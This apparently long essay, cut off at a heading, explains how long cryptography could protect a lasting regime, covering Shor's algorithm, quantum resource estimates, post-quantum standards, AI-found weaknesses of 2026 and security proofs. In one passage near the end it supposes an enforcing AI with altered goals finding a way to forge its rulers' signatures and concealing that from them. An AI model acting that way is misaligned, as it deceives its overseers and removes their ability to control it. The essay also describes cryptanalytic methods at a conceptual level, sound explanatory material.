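We start with a number picked at random, say 18, and repeatedly multiply by 18, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on until the 30th, which is 1, and then the list repeats, so the period is 30. The 15th remainder, halfway through, is 43. Squaring it gives the 30th, so 43² leaves a remainder of 1, and 77 must divide 43² − 1, which equals 42 × 44. Since 77 divides neither 42 nor 44, each must contain one of its prime factors. Euclid's method for finding common factors quickly extracts 7 from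 42 and 11 from 44.

The method fails for some starting numbers. For example, the powers of 15 repeat every five steps, and an odd number of steps has no halfway point. At least half of all starting numbers work, so a few attempts are enough.

For a number as small as 77, anyone can find the period by writing out the list. For an RSA key the list is far too long, so an attacker would use a quantum computer. To factor 77, the computer could hold all the exponents from 0 to 8,191 in superposition and compute the remainder for each. These remainders repeat every 30 exponents. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform detects this repetition, much as a spectrum analyser detects the pitch of a note. It makes amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except near multiples of 8,192/30, or about 273. If the computer then reads out 1,911, the period is probably 30, because 1,911/8,192 is extremely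 close to 7/30 and no other fraction with a denominator below 77 is as close. Sometimes the fraction simplifies, as 10/30 does to 1/3, and hides the true period, so the attacker runs the computer again.

The work in Shor's attack grows roughly with the cube of the RSA key's length, so doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times harder. Longer keys therefore can't protect RSA from it as they did from faster ordinary computers. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best ordinary attack on RSA-2048, a common version with 2,048-bit keys, takes about 2¹¹² operations. A quantum circuit published in 2025 needs about 2³³ of its most demanding operations. The two kinds of operation aren't directly comparable, but the idea behind Shor's algorithm gave the attacker an advantage of something like 80 bits, compared with 20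 from a million years of waiting. The danger of a very long period is that it gives people and machines more time to have ideas like Shor's.

The same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve schemes. The owner of a key adds a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, using a special rule for adding points, and the resulting point is the public key. An attacker can again recover the secret number by finding a hidden repetition, so only the calculations before and after the quantum step change. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists what now depends on these schemes, including signatures on software updates, the check that a computer is starting up with genuine software, and electronic passports. A regime's machines would rely on the first two to reject forged instructions.

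Shor's algorithm would almost certainly work. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof that a quantum computer of a stated size would find a factor of an RSA-2048 key at least two times in three. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) raised the guaranteed success rate to 99% for RSA keys that meet a technical condition and for the standard elliptic curve P-256. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm on such keys.

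### How large a machine would it take?

Designers typically assume that a physical qubit makes an error about once in a thousand operations, but factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions of operations. They therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which makes errors very rarely. The number of physical qubits is the usual measure of how hard a machine would be to build.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) set the benchmark for RSA with a design for a flat grid of superconducting qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) improved on that design for the same hardware, and Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, did the equivalent work for elliptic curves. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes qubits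 made of single atoms, which lasers hold and move. Pappalardo and colleagues assume "cat qubits", superconducting circuits in which one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare.

| Estimate | Year | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
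| Cain and colleagues | 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour |

The assumed hardware did not change between 2019 and 2025, so the twentyfold saving came entirely from better methods. Shor's algorithm works with remainders as long as the number it is factoring, and Gidney recalls a widespread assumption that handling a 2,048-bit remainder needed at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher disproved this with one of these new methods. It works with remainders for thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, so it never has to store a 2,048-bit number.

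That first version saved qubits but took much longer to run, because it needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. Gidney cut the number to about 6.5 billion. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026), Sharma and Lau reduced it to 2.55 billion by looking up table entries for several primes at once. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used a search guided by language models to bring it just under a billion. Both newer designs use more logical qubits than Gidney's, but far fewer than the 2019 design.

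The best attack may no longer be public. Babbush and colleagues at Google kept their elliptic-curve circuits secret because they thought the details could help attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that they had circuits of the stated size. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026), published soon afterward by an outsider, describes a circuit for the main step that needs 893 logical qubits, compared with up to 1,200 for Google's smaller design. An attacker with private improvements might need a smaller machine than any published estimate suggests.

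The smallest estimates also rest on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues' RSA figure requires cat qubits that go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only an hour without that error, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that even the million-qubit design optimistically assumes that every qubit works.

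Cain and colleagues report that experiments with atoms have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 qubits. Other experiments have trapped about 6,100 atoms but haven't computed anything with them. Cain and colleagues' elliptic-curve designs need roughly 20 to 50 times as many qubits as the 500 used so far, all working together for days or years. Estimates of when someone will solve this hard engineering problem matter a great deal to banks and governments, but much less to a regime planning for a million years, which should assume that its enemies will have large quantum computers at some point.

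Changing elliptic-curve keys more often would not be a reliable defence, because half of the attack depends only on the curve and a quantum computer can do that half in advance. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine prepared this way could recover a secret key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

### The replacements

In 2024 NIST published three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on an encryption key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are signature schemes. NIST's draft transition plan would disallow the older public-key schemes from 2035. Valsorda notes that Germany's security agency recommends against relying solely on the older key-agreement methods after 2031.

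The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of solving equations with small errors in them. A toy version has two secret numbers, 3 and 5, and arithmetic that wraps round at 17 as a clock's does at 12. The owner publishes equations such as 4*x* + 7*y* = 14 and 9*x* + 2*y* = 2. The true right-hand sides are 13 and 3, but the owner has shifted each by one. Anyone who solves the two equations in the usual way gets the wrong answer, *x* = 5 and *y* = 4. With more equations, an attacker could try all 289 pairs and see which one nearly fits every equation. ML-KEM has between 512 and 1,024 secret numbers and wraps round at 3,329, so trying all the combinations is hopeless.

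This is a lattice problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but usually in many more dimensions. Without errors, the right-hand sides that each possible set of secrets would give form a point on such a grid. The published right-hand sides form a point slightly off the grid, and the attacker has to find the nearest grid point. This is easy to do by eye in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions there are vastly more directions to check, and the time the standard methods take grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

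Shor's algorithm does not apply directly, because the problem has no obvious repeating pattern for it to find. But nobody has proved that a fast quantum method is impossible, and AI has already found one quantum attack on lattices, which the next section describes. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much effort into quantum attacks on the replacements as they have into Shor's algorithm, since trust in the new schemes depends on nobody having found a good attack. Valsorda says many users already leave a margin by choosing versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA above NIST's lowest security category, in case attacks on lattices improve a little.

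SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function, so it gives an attacker less structure to work with. To sign a single yes or no, the owner first picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each, then reveals the first secret for yes or the second for no. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published value. A forger would have to find an input that gives a published hash, and the best general quantum method for doing this against a good hash function is Grover's search. Each pair of secrets works only once, so SLH-DSA arranges an enormous number of one-time keys in a tree under one short public key.

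The drawback of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are large, at about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. That is a nuisance for a busy website but hardly matters for a constitution, or for the rare command for every machine to change keys. A cautious regime would probably sign those with SLH-DSA, perhaps alongside a lattice scheme so that a forger has to break both.

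An attacker can record an encrypted message and its key exchange now, then decrypt the message later with a quantum computer if the two parties agreed on their key using RSA or elliptic curves. Shor's algorithm can recover the key from the recorded exchange. Even a 256-bit AES key gives no protection, because the attacker doesn't have to search for it. A secret that has to last a million years is therefore already lost if an attacker has recorded it being sent this way.

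Systems that nobody can update have a similar problem. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins locked by an early method that exposes the public key. Many of the owners have died or lost their secret keys, so nobody can move those coins to a safer scheme, and the first person with a large enough quantum computer could take them. A regime could face the same problem with a distant probe or a forgotten base that still obeys orders signed under an old scheme.

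## What weaknesses has AI found in cryptography?

In mid-2025, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. By December 2026, the US government was urging operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their cryptography faster, partly because of flaws AI had found. Several unrelated findings came in between, and they were often conflated in rumours and headlines.

### AES and HAWK

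Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, found a weakness in a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* gave the details on 28 July 2026, and Live Science described the weakness on 7 August in *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*.

The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker chooses messages, obtains their encryptions under the unknown key, and guesses parts of the key to work inwards from both ends of the cipher. The attacker then uses a huge precomputed table to find which guesses agree in the middle. One stage of the best earlier attack required trying 256 values and looking each one up. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further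 savings the attack is in theory 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is still impractical. The cryptographer Matthew Green estimates on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that it would take about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, after the attacker had obtained 2¹⁰⁵ chosen encryptions under one key. A device encrypting a billion blocks a second would need about 1.3 quadrillion years to produce them. Changing keys once a century would therefore protect against this attack even if AES had only seven rounds.

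How Claude found the attack may matter more than the attack. Claude ended its first runs with messages saying that AES was too well studied to have anything easy left. An Anthropic researcher with no special knowledge of ciphers kept telling it to look for something new, and three days after the last of these messages it had the main idea. The whole search cost about $100,000. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was right.

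Claude found a more serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate in NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK's security assumes that, given two descriptions of the same lattice, it is hard to work out how to turn one into the other. Researchers already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help a forger, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one in about 60 hours, after one of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible and another had persisted. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

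That smallest version was a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The proposed versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore their intended strength. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor.

Green points out that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. SIKE was broken in much the same way, with a theorem published 25 years earlier. An AI that can read the whole literature and try every combination of known results may therefore find more flaws of this kind.

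The same model also attacked shortened versions of other ciphers. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude improved attacks on the old hash function SHA-1 by less than tenfold, most likely because people had already searched much harder for attacks on SHA-1 than on LEA.

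Researchers from Anthropic and several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the harder, full-strength ones. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the benchmark paper's abstract, which says that AI attacks may soon match the published state of the art and in places exceed it.

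### The lattice papers

The next findings were about how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer. In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption that a family of logic puzzles takes exponentially long to solve. In November, the cryptographer Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to turn the result into an attack on structured lattice problems, the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack needs only an ordinary computer, but *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) identifies no realistic size at which it would beat existing methods. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm merely tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

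On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced by a research version of Claude. Two weeks earlier it had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose and respond to such discoveries. The group's assessment came out the same day as the papers.

One of the four describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. In an ordinary lattice scheme, the owner publishes a separate list of random numbers for every equation. In a structured scheme, the owner publishes one list, which determines the others. If the first equation uses the numbers 3, 1, 4, 2, the second uses −2, 3, 1, 4. Each number moves one place to the right, and the last returns to the front with its sign changed. With blocks of 256 numbers, as in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, this makes each block of the public key 256 times smaller, but it also gives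 an attacker a pattern to exploit.

The best practical attacks on structured lattices don't use the pattern, so the number of steps they need grows exponentially with the block size *n*. The new attack does use it, and for a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If that multiple were 1, with logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. For an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same change would raise the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

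According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new method. By comparison, a Grover search for a 256-bit AES key, which is already infeasible, takes about 2¹²⁸ rounds. Attackers would therefore do much better with the methods they already had.

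The attack also slows steeply as the number of blocks rises. ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by adding more blocks of size 256, so choosing a larger version helps a good deal. FN-DSA, a lattice signature scheme that NIST is still standardizing, instead uses bigger blocks of 512 or 1,024, and the new method handles growth in block size best. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says the strength of all three should be reassessed but advises their users to do nothing for now.

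Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, was more pessimistic. In *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the attack paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) concluded that these structured problems could no longer be assumed to be hard for quantum computers. He had asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never got a fully convincing answer. After the paper appeared, he added that its effect on real schemes might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computing resources that extra blocks require. Tsai (2026) quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

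Nobody knows how far the attack will improve. Tsai also quotes a report that Anthropic said the method could not be extended into a practical threat. The review group expects improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will ever reduce the work needed to break the standards. SHA-1 was broken after researchers reduced the work of an attack from 2⁶⁹ to 2⁶³ operations. The gap between this attack and a practical one is far larger. Over a million years, I would put little weight on that gap, because a second idea as good as the first could remove most of it.

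The other three papers support the security of lattice schemes, and the review group says Anthropic's findings especially strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattice schemes. Anthropic also reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. A failed search is good evidence only if we know how thorough it was, so the group asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which schemes resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

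Anthropic released its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check establishes that the theorems are true as written in Lean. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models have compared those formal statements with the papers, so people could have missed an extra condition in the Lean version. A proof about how the required computation grows also doesn't establish how much computation it would take to break an actual key. Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's October theorem and found it sound, but the algorithm is useless on any input that fits in a computer.

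### The undisclosed weaknesses

For two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, published on 1 December, called those rumours unfounded. AI had helped factor two RSA challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, but the factoring was done by brute force, and both numbers are much smaller than the 2,048-bit numbers in common use.

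The next day the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other US bodies, it added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

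Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that night. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice schemes. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

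On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have not named the schemes or said what resources an attack would require.

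The flaws are probably in RSA, elliptic curves or both. NIST's post-quantum standards replace public-key schemes, so moving to them would not fix a weakness in AES. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which was briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing.

Filippo Valsorda went further in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, while RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might serve as a stopgap. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a large quantum computer to run it.

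The second inference seems stronger to me than the first. The NSA listed the discoveries "alongside" its concerns about quantum computing, which suggests that they pose a separate danger. But the methods it told operators to remove were not approved for those networks anyway, so the list is weak evidence about which schemes have the flaw. There is no public evidence that anyone can break a full-strength RSA or elliptic-curve key today.

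If ordinary computers can break elliptic curves at a realistic cost, an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages need not wait for a quantum computer to read them. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older method such as an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. But if elliptic curves are breakable, that traffic may depend on ML-KEM alone, and AI has recently lowered confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM.

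### How much trust does age earn?

A scheme's age is only a rough measure of how hard people have tried to break it. HAWK survived two years of expert review before Claude broke it with 60 hours of work. At that ratio, about 290 to one, Claude would need five or six weeks to match thirty years of human study. That estimate is surely too pessimistic for AES, which far more people have studied. Days of work by the same model improved attacks on a weakened version of AES by only a factor of a few hundred.

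Even so, the findings make the falling break rate among NIST's candidates less reassuring. The rate may have fallen because researchers were running short of ideas, rather than because the weakest designs had already been eliminated. If so, a new kind of attacker could raise the rate again for all schemes at once, including old ones. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985, so if Valsorda is right about it, a flaw went unnoticed in public for about forty years, longer than any scheme in the earlier table lasted before it was broken.

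Attacks found by AI threaten public-key schemes more than ciphers and hash functions. A public-key scheme needs a problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, but easy both ways for whoever holds the secret. Green notes that people have found only a handful of mathematical structures that work, and that too few researchers have studied them to be sure no good attacks remain. The designer of a cipher like AES doesn't need such a structure, and can scramble the data until nothing useful to an attacker is left. The results of 2026 mostly fit this pattern, although LEA shows the risk of trusting a cipher that few people have examined.

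Even if AI undermined every other public-key scheme, a regime's machines could still verify commands with SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme. They could no longer agree on a secret key over an open network, so the regime would have to deliver shared keys physically. If it did need lattices, it could easily handle the larger keys of unstructured lattices, whose security was better supported after 2026 than before.

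Replacing schemes every few decades also requires sound alternatives. The review group wants standards bodies to approve more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat slower. One of its members, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, advised in a post, "Have Plan B and Plan C ready before Plan A breaks" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*).

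In 2026 the defenders at least learned of the flaws first. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June, more than a month before publishing, and both companies reported the undisclosed flaws to the US government. But they did so by choice, and they point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. An attacker who found such flaws would have kept quiet, as the Allied codebreakers did about Enigma. Privacy International objects to secretly sharing flaws with intelligence agencies, which might use them, and wants companies to tell independent cryptographers early instead.

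If a regime has its own AI search for flaws, the AI would find them before any person knew of them. An enforcing AI with altered goals could find a way to forge its rulers' signatures and not report it. People would struggle to audit the search, since two people needed a month to check one honest result about AES.

A flaw is also hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of the lattice attack in advance, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known, without revealing the title. But anyone who guesses the text behind a hash can check the guess, and Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models generate plausible ones until one matched the hash.

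Announcing that a flaw exists gives attackers useful information, even without details. Claude's early runs on AES stopped because the model treated a better attack as out of reach, and it resumed after a few encouraging messages. Attackers everywhere now know that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical flaw, and they can make a good guess at where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. According to Otto, US federal agencies have until 2030, a deadline already brought forward from 2035.

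## Can any cryptography be proved unbreakable?

A regime could stop worrying about hidden flaws like HAWK's if someone proved that a scheme had none. Cryptographers publish "security proofs" for most modern public-key schemes, but nearly all of these rely on an unproven assumption. The schemes that need no such assumption require a constant supply of new secret keys.

### What a security proof shows

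The usual proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a cryptographic scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

Michael Rabin's 1979 public-key scheme has one of the simplest reductions. The public key is a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. The key's owner can easily work back to the square root because they know the primes.

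Suppose someone wants to factor *N* = 77 and has a program that finds these square roots without the primes. They pick a number at random, say 9, square it, and give the program the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 4. The squares of 2, 9, 68 and 75 all leave this remainder. The program receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which of them the person picked. Half the time it will return 2 or 75. These differ from 9 by 7 and 66, and each difference shares a prime factor with 77. A couple of tries are usually enough, so breaking Rabin's scheme is at least as hard as factoring.

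The proof is correct, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it isn't hard for a quantum computer. The proof also assumes that attackers can't get the owner to decrypt things for them. If the owner will decrypt any number an attacker sends, the attacker can send the 4, get back a 2, and factor the key by the same argument.

At real key sizes, a reduction can also guarantee much less security than the difficulty of the hard problem suggests. If solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and turning a break into a solution multiplies the work by a trillion (about 2⁴⁰), then the reduction guarantees only that a break takes at least about 2⁸⁸ steps.

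Newer security proofs often need more assumptions. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) constructs very short proofs that a long computation was done correctly. Its main theorem assumes that equations with small errors are hard to solve, as ML-KEM does. It also assumes that certain mathematical theorems are hard to prove, that randomness adds little to what computers can do efficiently, and that a problem about elliptic curves is hard, although a large quantum computer would solve it.

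AES has no reduction to a well-studied problem. Its designers proved that the simplest form of differential cryptanalysis would fail, because any one path that a difference between two messages can take through four rounds has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The proof doesn't cover other methods, such as the meet-in-the-middle attack that Claude improved.

### One-way functions and P versus NP

Ordinary cryptography requires at least that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse for almost all inputs. More exactly, if someone picks a random input of *n* bits and publishes the output, any efficient program's chance of finding an input that gives that output must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function against ordinary computers. Digital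 signatures and ciphers with short keys both need a one-way function, and in theory both can be built from any one-way function.

Nobody has proved that one exists. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

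If P equalled NP, an attacker could recover a cipher's key one bit at a time. Suppose the attacker has a few messages with their ciphertexts and asks whether any key starting with 0 turns these messages into these ciphertexts. This is an NP question, because anyone can quickly check a proposed key by encrypting with it, so it could be answered quickly if P equalled NP. If the answer is yes, the attacker next asks about keys starting with 00, and otherwise about keys starting with 10. A 256-bit key takes 256 questions. The same method would reverse any function that is quick to compute, so one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP.

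Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to prove a cipher unbreakable. It would mean that every fast method fails on some instances of some NP problem, but a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find. The Merkle–Hellman knapsack cipher was based on the problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Shamir's 1982 attack broke the cipher without making progress on the general problem, because it only had to solve the lists that the cipher produced.

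P ≠ NP is also about what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas a real key has a fixed length. Fortnow notes that if P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, practical programs might solve every case anyone cares about.

The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 is useless on problems of practical size for the same reason. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999, and researchers derived many other hardness results from it. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for the knapsack problem even in theory, because translating it into the right kind of puzzle adds too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow also predicts that the algorithm will never beat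 the puzzle-solving programs already in use.

The refutation of ETH should still lower confidence in other unproved hardness assumptions. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass needed only 18 pages for a self-contained refutation, a month after the first ones. Experts had relied on ETH for 27 years without finding a fairly short argument against it, much as Kani's theorem was available to break SIKE before anyone used it.

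### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how these questions turn out. He explained them with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Every problem must have an answer the class can check.

| World | Can the teacher stump Gauss? | What computational security allows |
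|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | Nothing |
| Heuristica | Only by searching for a hard problem about as long as Gauss would need to solve it | Nothing |
| Pessiland | Yes, but the teacher doesn't know the answer either | Nothing |
| Minicrypt | Yes, and the teacher can reveal the answer | Ciphers, authentication codes, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Yes, and the teacher can agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens | All of these, plus agreeing on keys in public |

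In Pessiland, the strangest of the five worlds, hard problems are plentiful, but nobody can create one together with its answer. Cryptography requires this, because someone who chooses a secret key and publishes something computed from it is creating a hard problem whose answer they already know.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports a broad consensus that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. The doubt is mostly about Cryptomania, because public-key encryption depends on so few mathematical ideas, and even McEliece, the oldest post-quantum scheme, now looks somewhat weaker. In August 2026, researchers with help from AI published an attack on it. By their preliminary estimates, finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security level requires.

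A dominant institution could operate comfortably in Minicrypt, using hash-based signatures and shared keys that it delivered by hand. Its subjects would lose more, because two strangers could no longer set up a private conversation over an open network without an intermediary to supply their keys. AI Frontiers warns that such an intermediary could read everything and that governments might ask it to. In Pessiland or below, the institution would lose its signatures too.

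### How close is a proof?

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two reasons, neither of them a proof, for believing that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have failed to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem. The second, which Gasarch calls more compelling, is that a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

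Experts disagree about how long a proof will take. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November of feeling "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. OpenAI's model had just proved that two *n* × *n* tables of numbers can be multiplied in about *n*^(9/4) steps, but not substantially fewer. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A week later, Fortnow wrote that nobody has a good approach to P versus NP and that he expects no proof in his lifetime. One reader objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect forecasting human mathematics very far ahead.

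Some of the excitement came from a related result. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if the computer may only add and multiply.

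Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence that P ≠ NP dropped from 97% to 95% when ETH fell, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%.

The result brings us very little closer to proving any cryptography unbreakable. A real computer can inspect individual bits and branch on their values, so it may have shortcuts that adding and multiplying don't allow. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't even imply the matching statement about ordinary logic circuits, which is weaker than what most people hope to prove about NP. Some problems are easier in the algebraic setting. For example, you can test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero by feeding it random numbers, but testing whether a simple logic circuit always gives "false" is as hard as anything in NP.

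The bound is also small at practical sizes. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about 3 million operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

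A theorem that protected a regime would have to be much more specific. It might state that any machine, ordinary or quantum, needs at least 2¹²⁰ operations to have even a one in a thousand chance of finding a random 256-bit key of a particular cipher. Nothing known in mathematics rules out such a theorem, and if someone proved it, technological maturity wouldn't weaken it. But in 2022 researchers were still very far from proving one. The best lower bound for any explicitly described function on unrestricted logic circuits was about 3.1 gates per input bit, or roughly 800 gates for 256 bits.

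Over a million years, whether the underlying problems are really hard matters far more than whether Aaronson or Fortnow is right about the date, because researchers with that much time would probably find a fast algorithm if one existed. A regime unwilling to assume the problems are hard would need schemes that are secure even if P = NP.

### The one-time pad

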